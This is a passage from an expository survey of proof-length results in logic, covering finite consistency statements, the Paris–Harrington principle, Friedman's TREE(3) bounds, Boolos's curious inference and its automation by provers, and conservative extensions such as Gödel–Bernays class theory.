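Pudlák later lowered the bound for theories with finitely many axioms to a constant multiple of n. Any contradiction of n symbols can be rewritten so that its formulas have depth at most proportional to √n, so it is enough to define truth for formulas up to that depth. The proofs in step 2 take about d² symbols for depth d, which is about n symbols when d is about √n. Repeated doubling also reaches J(n) in far fewer than n steps.

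This nearly matches the lower bound of n/(log n)², so neither part of the proof can be improved much. If proofs about truth up to depth d could be much shorter, or if much less depth were enough, Con(T, n) would have a proof shorter than the lower bound.

### Who needs such a proof?

*Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent* (Chow, 2018) considers the statement that PA has no proof of 0 = S0 shorter than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols. According to Chow, the mathematician Nelson believed only in systems weaker than PRA. An exhaustive search would produce a proof whose length has about 10³⁰¹ digits. Pudlák's method needs only some fixed power of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols, but this is still far too many to write down. The theorems apply only to large n, but if Friedman's square-root bound is already accurate at this size, every PA proof of the statement has roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ symbols or more. Friedman wants bounds with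 actual numbers for formal systems close to mathematical practice, and in 2017 he described progress on these as "rather unclear".

There are now three ways to prove Con(T, n), and the shorter ones assume more:

| Proof of Con(T, n) | Length in symbols | Axioms needed |
|---|---|---|
| Check every string | more than 9ⁿ | Q |
| Define truth up to a limited depth | at most a fixed power of n | T |
| Substitute n in Con(T) | about log n | T with Con(T) |

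Chow considers the second way less interesting philosophically, because anyone who finds proofs in T convincing presumably accepts Con(T) already. It also gives no reassurance to anyone who doubts T. If PA had a contradiction of 1,000 symbols, it would also have a barely longer proof of Con(PA, 2¹⁰⁰⁰), since everything follows from a contradiction. Exhaustive search would convince a sceptic, but nobody can carry it out. Nelson would have needed a feasible proof in a weaker theory. Pudlák conjectures that there is none, but proving his conjecture would also prove P ≠ NP.

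### An explicit speedup

The lower bound also shows how much adding Con(T) as an axiom shortens proofs of particular sentences. Let f be the tower function, and let Con(PA, f(n)) state that f(n) exists and that PA has no contradiction of at most f(n) symbols. If we add Con(PA) to PA as an axiom, we can prove this sentence in about log n symbols. The axiom rules out contradictions of every length, and PA proves that f has a value for every input, so we only have to substitute n.

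In PA alone, every proof of Con(PA, f(n)) has at least f(n)ᵇ symbols, for some fixed positive b. To see this, let m be the value of f(n). A calculation in PA proves that f(n) = m in at most a fixed power of log m symbols. Adding this calculation to a proof of Con(PA, f(n)) gives a proof of Con(PA, m), which has at least mᵃ symbols by Friedman's bound. The calculation accounts for only a tiny fraction of these symbols, so the proof of Con(PA, f(n)) must contain almost all of them.

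For n = 6, even if b is only 1/100, every proof in PA has at least 2ᵏ symbols, where k is a number with 19,727 digits. With Con(PA) as an axiom, a proof for n = 1,000 is only slightly longer than one for n = 6, because 1,000 has only seven more binary digits than 6.

Pudlák proves this for any sufficiently strong theory T and any increasing function f that T proves to have a value for every input, provided T can verify each value quickly relative to its number of digits. If verification takes too long, we can replace f(n) with 2^s, where s is the number of steps a program for f takes on input n. This new function is at least as large as f, and we can check whether its value is m by running the program for only log m steps.

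The sentences H(n) gave an equally large speedup for every computable function, but each is a statement about its own proofs. The Ehrenfeucht–Mycielski theorem applies to any unprovable axiom, but doesn't identify the theorems whose proofs the axiom shortens. Con(T, f(n)) is explicit, and someone who worries about contradictions in T could want to know whether it is true. But this speedup requires the larger theory to prove Con(T), which excludes cases such as the speedup of class theory over set theory.

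### Short proofs that a long proof exists

T can also prove the sentence "T proves Con(T, f(n))" in about log n symbols, with no new axiom. As with G(N), the proof handles all n at once by cases and doesn't establish which case holds. Either T is inconsistent and proves everything, or checking every string of at most f(n) symbols gives a proof of Con(T, f(n)).

This argument shows that a proof of Con(T, f(n)) exists, and if T is consistent, that proof has at least f(n)ᵇ symbols. For n = 6, the proof is too long for anyone to write down, but the proof that it exists may fit in a book. Parikh had found a similar gap between the two lengths in 1971, and Con(T, f(n)) is an example with a clear meaning.

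Someone who accepts Con(T) as an axiom obtains Con(T, f(n)) itself, while someone who accepts only T learns that T proves Con(T, f(n)) and must still infer that the sentence is true. This inference is safe if T is consistent, because a finite calculation in T would refute the sentence if it were false. But if T is inconsistent, it proves Con(T, f(n)) even when f(n) is large enough for the sentence to be false. The short proof therefore avoids writing out the long one, but concluding that T has no contradiction of at most f(n) symbols still requires assuming that T is consistent. A similar assumption matters when people rely on a verified proof checker instead of a written-out proof.

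### No such bounds for open problems

Finite consistency statements are among the few explicit sentences with proved lower bounds on the length of their proofs in theories as strong as PA and ZFC. The method depends on the link between Con(T, n) and the self-referential sentence G(m). Nobody has found a comparable link for an ordinary open problem such as Goldbach's conjecture or P versus NP, and no such bound is known for any of them. In 1998 Pudlák noted the same obstacle in neighbouring fields. Logicians could show that a universal sentence was unprovable in a fragment of arithmetic only if the sentence was built by methods like Gödel's, and complexity theorists could separate classes of problems only where such methods applied.

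Pudlák also argues that a lower bound for an open problem might explain less than one would hope. Suppose someone proved that P ≠ NP has no feasible proof in ZFC. P ≠ NP might still have a short proof in ZFC with the added axiom Con(ZFC), which Pudlák calls "simple and intuitively correct". The result would then seem to explain why nobody has found a proof in ZFC, but not why the question is hard to settle in the stronger theory. Pudlák therefore suggests that logicians should also study weak theories and try to find out which are adequate for which problems.

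## Finite combinatorial theorems with infeasible proofs, from the 1980s

So far, every explicit sentence with only very long proofs in PA or ZFC has been about formal proofs. In 1977 Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington found a true theorem about colouring finite sets of numbers that PA cannot prove. PA proves each individual case, but with less induction some of these proofs become far too long to write down. In the 1980s Harvey Friedman studied a theorem about trees that gives a single short statement whose proofs are all too long to write down, even in theories much stronger than PA.

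### The Paris–Harrington theorem

Among any six people, there are three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. This is a small case of a theorem that Frank Ramsey proved around 1930. For any k, m and n, there is a number N such that, however we colour the n-element subsets of {0, 1, …, N − 1} with k colours, some set of at least m numbers has all its n-element subsets in one colour. Logicians call such a set homogeneous. In the example, we colour pairs of people (n = 2) with two colours (k = 2) and look for a homogeneous set of three people (m = 3).

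The Paris–Harrington principle also requires the homogeneous set to be large, meaning that its size is at least its smallest member. The set {3, 8, 20} is large, but {4, 8, 20} is not. This requirement changes nothing for six people numbered 0 to 5, because any three of them include someone numbered 3 or lower.

The effect is easier to see if we colour single numbers, so that n is 1. With ten colours, 21 numbers guarantee three of the same colour, but we need 770 to guarantee a large set of at least three in one colour. We can put off such a set by giving the first colour to 0 and 1, the second to 2 and 3, the third to 4, 5 and 6, the fourth to 7 through 12, and so on. Each later colour can cover almost as many numbers as all the earlier ones together, so the total nearly doubles each time.

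*A Context for Paris-Harrington Combinatorial Principle* (2018) gives the usual proof that a suitable N always exists. Suppose that for some k, m and n every N had a bad colouring, one without a large homogeneous set of m or more numbers. These colourings form an infinite tree, in which each colouring branches into its finitely many bad extensions to one more number. The tree therefore has an infinite path, which colours the n-element subsets of all the natural numbers. By the infinite version of Ramsey's theorem, some infinite set H is homogeneous for this colouring. Enough of the first members of H then form a large homogeneous set of at least m numbers, which contradicts the assumption that every colouring on the path is bad.

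### Why PA cannot prove it

The proof uses infinite sets, which second-order arithmetic can handle but PA cannot, though the principle could still have had a different proof in PA. In *A Mathematical Incompleteness in Peano Arithmetic* (1977), Paris and Harrington used Gödel's second theorem to rule this out. They showed, by an argument that can be formalized in PA, that the principle implies Con(PA). If PA is consistent, it cannot prove Con(PA), so it cannot prove the principle either.

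Another explanation relies on how fast N grows. A theory proves a function total if it proves that some program for the function stops on every input. The list of functions that starts with doubling, powers and towers continues in the same way beyond the Ackermann function. The Ackermann function is at stage ω, the first infinite stage. After it come stages ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, later ω² and ω to the power ω, and then ever taller towers of ω. The first stage after all these towers is ε₀. PA proves the functions at all earlier stages total, but the function F at stage ε₀ eventually exceeds every function that PA proves total.

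 Freund credits this result to Georg Kreisel, Stanley Wainer and Helmut Schwichtenberg.

Jussi Ketonen and Robert Solovay showed in 1981 that the numbers N grow as fast as F. *Proof Lengths for Instances of the Paris-Harrington Principle* (Freund 2016) works out a version in which eight colours and sets of n + 3 numbers require an N of at least F(n), for every n from 15 up. PA therefore cannot prove the principle. If it did, it would also prove that a search for N always succeeds, and so it would prove the totality of a function that outgrows every function it can prove total, which is a contradiction.

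According to *Some Problems in Logic* (2019), the principle stays unprovable, even for three colours, if we add every true universal sentence, including Con(PA), to PA. Suppose PA with a true universal sentence A proves that a search always succeeds. Then PA alone proves that a program looking for either the result or a counterexample to A always stops. Since A has no counterexample, the program always finds the result, so adding A gives no faster-growing provably total functions.

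### From fast growth to long proofs

For particular k, m and n, the statement that a suitable N exists is a true existential sentence. Even Q proves it, by checking every colouring for a suitable N, but the length of that proof is at least N.

If an arithmetically sound theory T proves an existential sentence, there is a smallest number that makes the sentence true. Let W(s) be the largest of these numbers for the existential sentences that T proves in at most s symbols. If the smallest N for some case of the principle is larger than W(s), then T has no proof of that case with s symbols or fewer.

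W is computable, since a program can list the proofs and search for the numbers. But W eventually exceeds every function f that T proves total, because proving in T that f(n) has a value takes only about log n symbols plus a constant. A case therefore has only long proofs in T if its smallest N is enormous even compared with the values of functions that T proves total.

PA has fairly short proofs of all the cases even though it does not prove the general principle, so the principle's unprovability is not enough to show that individual cases need long proofs. Freund notes that a primitive recursive function maps each k and n to a natural proof that a suitable N exists for every m. These proofs use more complex induction as n grows, so they don't combine into one proof for all n.

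### How much induction a case needs

Induction of level j applies to formulas that consist of a mechanical test preceded by at most j alternating groups of "there is" and "for every", starting with "there is". PA includes induction of every level, but each proof in PA uses only finitely many levels.

If we fix the level, the proofs become extremely long. For the cases with n colours and sets of n numbers, where the homogeneous set must have at least n + 1 members, Freund shows that the smallest code of a proof at the fixed level eventually exceeds every function of n that PA proves total. PA can prove that all existential theorems of that level are true, so it can also prove that a function turning each such proof into a suitable N is total. A proof with a small code would yield an N that is too small.

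In Freund's main theorem, the level rises with n. Here a proof is "short" if a primitive recursive function of n bounds its code. The lower bounds hold for all large enough n.

| Colours | Level of induction | Smallest proof |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to the power 35(n − 2)² | n − 1 | short |
| 10 to the power 35(n − 2)² | n − 2 | code above F(n − 3) |
| 8 | n − 1 | short |
| 8 | n − 2 | unknown |
| 8 | n − 3 | code above F(n − 4) |

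With the larger number of colours, removing a single level of induction is enough to make the proofs infeasibly long. Each level is a different theory, so the argument for a fixed level does not apply directly. Freund therefore defines a "slow proof", an ordinary proof of level j + 1 paired with the number F(j). Proofs that use more complex induction then have larger codes, so one argument can cover all the levels.

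Freund does not calculate how large n must be, and concedes that n could be too large for the theorem to matter in practice. In return, the result does not depend on the details of how one writes proofs. Freund also argues that if a sequence of proofs follows one intelligible idea, one should be able to confirm by elementary reasoning that the idea works. Proofs that grow like F are too long for that, so the proofs that use too little induction cannot follow such an idea.

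### Kruskal's theorem and TREE(3)

In 1960 Joseph Kruskal proved that in any infinite sequence of finite trees, some tree embeds in a later one. Each tree has a root, and its vertices may carry labels. An embedding sends different vertices to different vertices, preserves labels, and sends the nearest common ancestor of two vertices to the nearest common ancestor of their images.

Friedman obtained finite statements by limiting the size of the trees. TREE(k) is the length of the longest sequence of trees, with vertices labeled from 1 to k, in which the ith tree has at most i vertices and no tree embeds in a later one. Kruskal's theorem and the earlier argument about infinite paths imply that this length is finite.

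The first tree is always a single vertex. With one label, it embeds in every other tree, so TREE(1) = 1. With two labels, if the first vertex has label 1, all later trees can use only label 2. The second tree can have two vertices and the third one vertex, which embeds in any tree that might follow, so TREE(2) = 3. TREE(3) is also finite, but far too large to write down even with towers of exponents.

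The main lower bound concerns a theory called ACA₀ + Π¹₂-BI. It is a fragment of arithmetic of order 2, much stronger than PA, that allows induction along any well-ordering for statements of the form "for every set there is a set such that …". In 1985 Rick Smith published Friedman's argument that any proof in this theory that TREE(6) exists has at least tower(1000) symbols, where tower is the tower function. Friedman (2006), in *271:Clarification of Smith Article*, corrected some details of the argument:

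1. Suppose the theory has a proof, with code x, that TREE(6) exists. An analysis of the theory turns this proof into a long sequence of trees with labels 1 and 2, none of which embeds in a later one. The sequence is at least as long as the smallest number that makes the theorem true, and its ith tree has at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ˣ + i vertices.
2. These trees are too big to start a sequence for TREE(6). Friedman therefore puts tower(1008) smaller trees in front of them. Each contains a label from 3 to 6, so it cannot embed in a tree that has only labels 1 and 2.
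3. If x is at most tower(1006), the size limit has passed 2¹⁰⁰⁰ˣ by the time the smaller trees run out. The combined sequence is then longer than the theorem allows, which is a contradiction.

Most of the smaller trees have two branches. The left one is a chain of about a thousand vertices, and the right one is a chain with labels 1 and 2. Whenever the left chain loses a vertex, the right chain can grow to the current size limit, and almost every way of labelling it gives another tree. Each lost vertex therefore adds another exponential to the length of the sequence.

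Friedman (2006), in *273:Sigma01/optimal/size*, extended the bound to TREE(3), which also exceeds the running time of every Turing machine that the theory can prove, in at most tower(1000) symbols, to halt from a blank tape. Let p be the longest of these running times. In a later posting, *Clarification of Smith Article*, Friedman (2006) sketched a proof that the weaker theory ATR needs more than p symbols to prove that TREE(3) exists. The stronger theory can prove, in at most tower(2000) symbols, that some number q exceeds everything ATR can reach in p symbols (W(p) for ATR). The bound on TREE(3) also holds with 2000 in place of 1000, so TREE(3) is larger than the smallest such q, and ATR therefore cannot reach it in p symbols.

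Friedman estimates that if we allow the same kind of induction for all statements about numbers and sets, proving that TREE(3) exists takes at most "a perfectly normal number like a trillion" symbols.

PA can prove in a few symbols that it has a proof of Con(PA, f(n)), even when that proof is too long to write. The theories considered here have no such shortcut for "TREE(3) exists". They prove that every existential theorem of Q is true, so a short proof that Q proves "TREE(3) exists" would give a short proof that TREE(3) exists. Friedman (2006), in *Re Harvey Friedman's "Sigma01/optimal" 24 Mar (I)*, applies this to people who reject impredicative definitions, which define a set by referring to a collection that contains it. They can prove in principle that TREE(3) exists, but without the definitions they reject, they cannot feasibly prove even that such a proof exists.

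### Trees without labels

The same thing happens with unlabelled trees if the first tree may be larger. Let tree(n) be the length of the longest sequence of unlabelled trees in which the ith tree has at most i + n vertices and no tree embeds in a later one. Then tree(1) = 2 and tree(2) = 5. Friedman (2006) guessed in *289:Integer Thresholds in FFF* that tree(3) was well under 100.

Giroux (2026), in *A Lower Bound for Kruskal's Weak Tree Function*, showed with an explicit sequence that it is at least 844,424,930,131,960. Most of the trees in the sequence have two legs. When the legs are equally long, one vertex is removed from the right leg and the left leg grows to the size limit. The left leg then loses one vertex at a time until the legs match again. Each round takes about twice as long as the one before. By the 95th tree both legs have 46 vertices, and removing them takes about 4 × 10¹⁴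 steps. The size limit then allows a single chain of about 4 × 10¹⁴ vertices, which can also lose one vertex at a time. Giroux conjectures that no longer sequence exists.

According to Friedman, any proof in PA that tree(4) exists has at least A(10) symbols, where A is the Ackermann function. He also states that at most 10,000 symbols, or a few pages, are enough for a proof in ACA, which adds to PA the sets that formulas about numbers can define.

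However, Friedman's postings support these figures with sketches and estimates, not complete formal proofs. Freund points out that such explicit bounds can depend on how one formalizes proofs and are hard to establish in full detail. The wrong guess about tree(3) concerned a value Friedman had only explored by hand, so it does not count against the lower bounds, but it shows how unreliable intuition is here.

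### Long finite sequences

Large numbers can arise without strong axioms. Friedman considered sequences x₁, x₂, x₃, … of letters from an alphabet of k letters, and compared the blocks from xᵢ to x₂ᵢ. Let n(k) be the length of the longest sequence in which no block is a subsequence of a later block, where a subsequence may skip letters. Then n(1) = 3 and n(2) = 11. One sequence of length 11 is 01110000000, whose blocks are 01, 111, 1100, 10000 and 000000.

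Friedman (1998) proved in *21:Long Sequences/Update* that n(3), the value for three letters, is larger than the 7,198th function on the list that starts with doubling, applied to 158,386. An earlier bound had used only the seventh function, applied to 184. The improvement came from Randall Dougherty's computer search on a related problem with two letters, in which the comparison starts at the kth block. The longest sequences in that problem have 11, 31 and 199 letters for k = 1, 2 and 3, and at least 187,205 for k = 4.

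*24:Predicatively Unfeasible Integers* (Friedman 1998) places the numbers n(k), including the huge n(3), "well within" PA, which needs induction of about level 3 to prove that n(k) exists for every k. If the three letters label the vertices of a binary tree instead of forming a sequence, and we compare blocks of levels, the corresponding number is much harder to reach. Friedman claims that ATR₀, a version of ATR with restricted induction, cannot prove in A(5) symbols that any program outputs a number that large.

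The definition of n(3) is also short enough to encode in a small Turing machine. *Friedman's "Long Finite Sequences"* (Vielhaber, Canales Chacón and Jara Ceballos, 2023) constructs explicit Turing machines that halt after more than n(3) steps.

### Are these ordinary theorems?

The 1977 abstract calls the Paris–Harrington principle "a reasonably natural theorem of finitary combinatorics". The obvious objection is that the condition that a set be "large" is unnatural. It compares the size of a set with one of its members, so the principle depends on how the objects are numbered, while Ramsey's theorem about six people does not. Mathematicians had no use for this condition before logicians needed a theorem that can't be proved in Peano arithmetic.

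Other examples are less open to this objection. Reuben Goodstein published one in 1944, and Laurence Kirby and Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove it. It concerns sequences that start with a number written in base 2, with the exponents also in base 2. The first step replaces every 2 with 3 and subtracts 1, the next replaces every 3 with 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. The sequence always reaches 0, although starting from 4 this takes more than 10¹²¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ steps. *Predicatively Unprovable Termination of the Ackermannian Goodstein Process* (Arai, Fernández-Duque and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that writes numbers with the Ackermann function. This version also always ends, but proving that requires impredicative definitions.

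Kruskal's theorem has the best claim to be ordinary mathematics, since Kruskal proved it for its own sake. But it is about infinite sequences, and Friedman added the size limits to get a finite statement. Nobody had asked for the value of TREE(3) before. Friedman has kept looking for better examples, including finite statements that require large cardinals, in *Finite functions and the necessary use of large cardinals* (1998). He described newer statements, about sets of points with rational coordinates, as "Perfectly Natural" in *562: Perfectly Natural Review #1* (2014).

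Some doubt that such examples matter to the rest of mathematics. Solomon Feferman thought important open questions were unlikely to need axioms beyond ZFC, and cited Fermat's Last Theorem as a reason to try harder with the existing axioms. Friedman himself conjectured that very weak arithmetic is enough to prove the finite theorems that mathematicians ordinarily publish.

The examples show that sentences that aren't about proofs can also have infeasible proofs. But the argument from growth rates applies only to existential sentences whose smallest witness is enormous. Goldbach's conjecture and the four colour theorem are universal sentences, which have no witness to measure, so the argument gives no lower bound on the length of their proofs.

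## Boolos's inference of 1987 and the machines that tried it

Very large numbers can make proofs infeasible even in pure logic, without any axioms of arithmetic or set theory. In *A Curious Inference* (1987), George Boolos described an argument with five premises whose conclusion follows in first-order logic, but only by a derivation too long for anyone ever to write down. First-order logic has variables only for objects, while second-order logic also has variables for sets of objects. In second-order logic, the derivation takes a few pages at most. *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (Ketland, 2025) presents the argument as a concrete case of the speedup that Gödel announced in 1936.

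### The inference

The premises use a constant 1, a symbol s for "the next one after", a function f of two arguments and a property D. Here 2 stands for s(1), 3 for s(s(1)), and so on.

1. f(n, 1) = 2, for every n.
2. f(1, s(x)) = s(s(f(1, x))), for every x.
3. f(s(n), s(x)) = f(n, f(s(n), x)), for every n and x.
4. The object 1 has D.
5. Whenever x has D, s(x) has D too.

The conclusion is D(f(5, 5)).

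If the objects are the positive whole numbers, the first three premises determine every value of f. The first two give f(1, x) = 2x. The third makes each value of f(2, x) double the one before it. For example, f(2, 3) = f(1, f(2, 2)) = f(1, 4) = 8. Each value of f(3, x) is 2 to the power of the one before it, and each value of f(4, x) is an exponential tower of twos whose height is the previous value.

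| x | f(1, x) | f(2, x) | f(3, x) | f(4, x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 65,536 | a tower of 65,536 twos |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | a number with 19,729 digits | a tower of f(4, 4) twos |

The values f(n, n) are those of the Ackermann function. For n = 5, f(5, 3) already equals f(4, 4), the tower of 65,536 twos. Then f(5, 4) is f(4, f(4, 4)), and f(5, 5) is f(4, f(5, 4)).

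### Climbing one step at a time

The obvious derivation starts from D(1) and applies premise 5 until it reaches D(f(5, 5)), which takes f(5, 5) − 1 applications. No derivation without lemmas can use fewer, because the argument that a cut-free proof cannot skip a number also holds with D in place of the predicate I.

Boolos's own bound covers derivations that use lemmas. Under this bound, any derivation of the conclusion from the premises in the system M of Benson Mates's textbook *Elementary Logic* has at least f(4, 4) symbols. Boolos warned readers not to confuse this number, an exponential stack of 65,536 twos, with 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, which has only 19,729 digits.

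Lemmas don't help enough here because there is a limit to how much they can shorten a derivation. Removing the lemmas from a derivation of L symbols gives one whose number of steps is at most a tower of roughly 2L twos. If L were below f(4, 4), this tower would be smaller than f(4, 6), which is itself far smaller than f(5, 5). So f(4, 4) is a very cautious lower bound, and the shortest first-order derivation must be far longer.

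### The second-order proof

The comprehension principle of second-order logic is that for any formula there is a set of exactly the objects that satisfy it. Boolos's short proof applies this principle five times. A set is inductive if it contains 1 and contains s(x) whenever it contains x.

1. Let N be the set of objects that belong to every inductive set. N is itself inductive, so it contains 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. By definition, N is also part of every inductive set. To show that everything in N has some property, it is therefore enough to show that the objects with that property form an inductive set.
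2. Let E be the set of objects in N that have D. Premises 4 and 5 make E inductive, so it contains 2.
3. Let Q be the set of all x for which f(1, x) is in E. Q contains 1 because f(1, 1) = 2. If f(1, x) is in E, then so is f(1, s(x)), which is two steps further on. Q is therefore inductive, and f(1, x) is in E for every x in N.
4. Let M be the set of all n such that f(n, x) is in E for every x in N. By step 3, M contains 1.
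5. Suppose M contains n, and let P be the set of all x for which f(s(n), x) is in E. P contains 1 because f(s(n), 1) = 2. If P contains x, then f(s(n), x) is in E and hence in N. Since M contains n, f(n, f(s(n), x)) is also in E. By premise 3 this is f(s(n), s(x)), so P contains s(x). P is therefore inductive, which means that M contains s(n).
6. M is now inductive too, so it contains 5. Since 5 is in N, f(5, 5) is in E and has D.

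The proof never calculates f(5, 5). To prove D(f(100, 100)) instead, we would only have to add the steps showing that N contains 100.

The set N supplies the induction that the premises lack. Premises 4 and 5 do not imply that every object has D, because some objects may not be reachable from 1. Benzmüller and Kerber point out in *A Lost Proof* that an induction axiom would give D for every object almost at once, and then D(f(5, 5)) as a special case. Boolos instead works with the members of N, for which induction holds by definition, and proves that f never leads out of N.

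The same definitions could not work as abbreviations in first-order logic. Step 4 uses N to define M, and step 6 applies the definition of N to M. Benzmüller and Kerber consider replacing "every inductive set" in the definition of N with a condition on M alone, but that would be circular, since M is itself defined from N. The definition of N is impredicative because it has to cover all sets at once, including sets that can only be defined later by using N.

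Ketland rearranges the proof to separate two parts that Boolos combined. The first three premises imply that N contains f(x, y) whenever it contains x and y. The last two imply that everything in N has D. The argument uses nothing else about D and does not need to assume that different objects have different successors.

### What does the example say about logic?

We readily recognise that Boolos's inference is valid, but no person or machine could complete a standard first-order derivation of it. Boolos concludes from this that no standard first-order derivation system is "a satisfactory idealization of the psychological mechanisms" by which we recognise first-order consequences (quoted in Ketland, 2005, *Some more curious inferences*).

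This is convincing about what people do not do, but it is weaker evidence that they reason in second-order logic, since they might rely on beliefs about numbers or sets. Benzmüller and Kerber think that someone who did not know the principle of induction would have almost no chance of inventing the trick. If so, recognising the inference depends partly on having already learned some mathematics.

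The short proof can also be written in first-order logic if we add axioms. First-order set theory treats sets as objects, so its axioms can supply the sets N, E, Q, P and M. Five first-order axioms added to Boolos's premises are enough, each stating that one of these sets exists (for P, one set for each n). The short proof then becomes a first-order proof of about the same length. It is short because we assume that these sets exist, and second-order notation is only one way to express that assumption.

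The reply doesn't refute Boolos's bound, which concerns derivations from the original five premises. The conclusion follows without the new axioms, but a short proof requires them. Whether this is a limitation of first-order logic depends on whether comprehension counts as part of logic or as an assumption about sets. Ketland accepts either reading of the short proof.

Ketland uses the example against nominalism, the view that numbers, sets and functions do not exist. A nominalist presumably agrees that Boolos's inference is valid, but the only feasible proof of its validity mentions sets. Ketland argues that the nominalist therefore has no acceptable reason to believe the inference is valid. A nominalist could reply that set theory is reliable for finding first-order consequences even if there are no sets, but would then have to justify that reliability without assuming sets, and checking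 the results against direct derivations is impossible here.

One of Ketland's more ordinary examples is that if 100 people each live in exactly one of 99 houses, at least two of them share a house. This takes a few lines to prove with sets and functions. Ketland estimates that the shortest derivation in a first-order language without numbers probably has more than 10⁸ symbols. This bound is not proved, and a computer could easily check a derivation of 10⁸ symbols, which would take up only about 100 megabytes. Boolos's example is stronger because its lower bound is a theorem and no computer could handle a derivation that long.

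### Checking the short proof by computer

In 2007, Christoph Benzmüller and Chad Brown published versions of the short proof in two proof assistants, Mizar and Omega. Mizar is based on first-order logic and set theory, so the Mizar version is a working example of the reply above. Omega uses higher-order logic, which allows variables for sets, sets of sets and so on.

In June 2022 Ketland published two versions in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that also uses higher-order logic. The first follows Boolos closely and has eighteen lemmas. It leaves out P as a named set because P's definition depends on n, which Ketland found awkward to express. The second follows the rearranged proof and has fourteen lemmas. Isabelle's automatic methods quickly proved each lemma, but Ketland had chosen the definitions and written out every lemma in advance.

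These checks confirm that the short proof is correct, which few would have doubted. It is harder to determine how much of the proof a program could find without help.

### Why automatic provers missed it

In 2001 Benzmüller and Kerber argued that automating the proof was "very far out of reach". First-order provers cannot express the definition of N, so they can only search for the enormous derivation. Higher-order provers can express it, but they had a less obvious problem.

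These provers usually work without comprehension axioms, because their notation can name a set directly, as in "the set of x such that f(1, x) is in E". If a theorem contains a variable for a set, the prover finds a suitable set mainly by looking for one that makes two expressions match, and sometimes by trying general forms of formula. Boolos's premises and conclusion contain no such variable, so the prover has nowhere to insert a set and behaves like a first-order prover. Benzmüller and Kerber call the short proof "lost" for this reason.

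One remedy would be to add an axiom such as "b or not b", where b can stand for any formula. The prover could then construct N by substitution, but it would have to search through formulas almost blindly. Benzmüller and Kerber also note that a program cannot easily determine whether a new definition has brought it closer to a proof, and the short proof needs several definitions in a row. They suggested that a prover should monitor its own search, detect that repeated use of premise 5 is hopeless, and reformulate the problem.

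Two decades later, provers needed much less help. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (2024), Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues gave variants of the problem to automatic higher-order provers. E, Leo-III and Zipperposition found short proofs once the problem included suitable definitions. The provers found the necessary higher-order lemmas themselves, which surprised the researchers. *Automation of Boolos' Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (2022), by the same group, gives an almost automatic proof in Isabelle that needs only one or two definitions.

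Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026) report in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* that the provers solve the problem in milliseconds when given a single definition, that of "inductive". This definition adds no logical strength, since one can replace "inductive" with its meaning wherever it appears. It probably helps so much because it applies to every set X and so brings a set variable into the problem. It also makes the important formulas shorter, and a search is more likely to reach a short formula than a long one.

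The provers failed to generate the one definition that makes the short proof accessible. In 2022 the researchers thought full automation was within reach, but in October 2026 *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* still described the usual methods for introducing such definitions as far too weak in general.

It also points out that computer science students learn that more expressive logics are harder to automate, but in this example the more expressive logic makes a proof feasible. Both can be true, because comprehension makes the shortest proof much shorter but also gives the prover far more formulas to try at each step. Benzmüller and Kerber expected "extremely bushy search spaces" for this reason. The prover still has to find the short proof, and in this case a person had to supply the definition that narrowed the search.

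Provers based on language models work differently, because they can propose definitions learned from existing mathematics. The definition of "inductive" is standard in mathematics, and both Boolos's proof and Ketland's versions are public, so a model may have seen them in training. Its success on Boolos's inference would therefore not show that it had invented the definition. A more informative test would use a new problem whose short proof depends on an unpublished definition.

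## Stronger theories that prove nothing new, since the late 1980s

In Boolos's example, comprehension makes a derivation feasible, but the conclusion follows from the five premises without it. Logicians call such an extension conservative, meaning that it proves no new sentences in the language of the smaller theory, though it may have variables for new objects, such as sets. Some extensions are conservative only for sentences of a certain form, such as existential sentences.

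A conservative extension cannot shorten proofs as drastically as a new axiom like Con(PA), because a program can compute a limit on how much it shortens them. For each number l, the program lists all proofs of at most l symbols in the larger theory, picks out the conclusions in the smaller theory's language, and searches for a proof of each in the smaller theory. Every search succeeds because the extension is conservative, and the length of the longest proof found limits how long a proof the smaller theory needs for any of these conclusions.

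Interest in such extensions goes back to Hilbert. Zach's *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* describes how Hilbert wanted to justify reasoning about infinite totalities by proving, with finite methods alone, that it never leads to a contradiction. Gödel's second theorem rules this out for mathematics as a whole. A conservation result achieves part of Hilbert's aim, because if the larger theory were inconsistent, it would prove 0 = 1, and the smaller theory would then prove it too. But the proof that remains after removing the infinite objects may be too long to write down.

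Kołodziejczyk, Wong and Yokoyama (2020) observe in *Ramsey's theorem for pairs, collection, and proof size* that, in the prominent examples, typically either the larger theory shortens some proofs by a tower of exponentials, or every proof in it can be translated into a proof in the smaller theory that is at most polynomially longer.

### Adding classes to ZFC

Gödel–Bernays class theory (GB) adds classes to ZFC. A class is a collection of sets that may be too large to be a set itself, such as the collection of all sets. GB provides a class for every property of sets that one can state without quantifying over classes. It proves the same sentences about sets as ZFC, because any structure that satisfies ZFC also satisfies GB once we add its definable classes.

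In 1986 Pudlák proved that GB nevertheless shortens some proofs by a tower of exponentials. His proof uses an unpublished lemma of Solovay's that GB can prove ZFC has no short contradictions, for a notion of "short" that GB cannot prove applies to every number. One way to prove the lemma uses truth lists, like those that second-order arithmetic has for PA. A number x is called good if there is a class that records which formulas of depth at most x hold of which sets.

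- The number 0 is good, and if x is good, so is x + 1, because each truth class defines the next without quantifying over classes.
- GB cannot conclude by induction that every number is good. "There is a class" quantifies over classes, and GB has induction only for properties that do not.
- For a single good x, we can fix one truth class and use induction on the lines of a proof, as in the consistency proof for PA. ZFC therefore has no contradiction of at most x symbols.

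GB therefore proves Con(ZFC, x) for every good x. Good numbers have the two properties that the predicate I had in the proof that reached 65,536 in five steps, so the same lemmas about larger and larger jumps show that some very large numbers are good. GB has a proof of about n² symbols that tower(n) is good, and Con(ZFC, tower(n)) follows. By the lower bound for finite consistency statements, every ZFC proof of Con(ZFC, tower(n)) has at least tower(n)ᵃ symbols, for some fixed a > 0.

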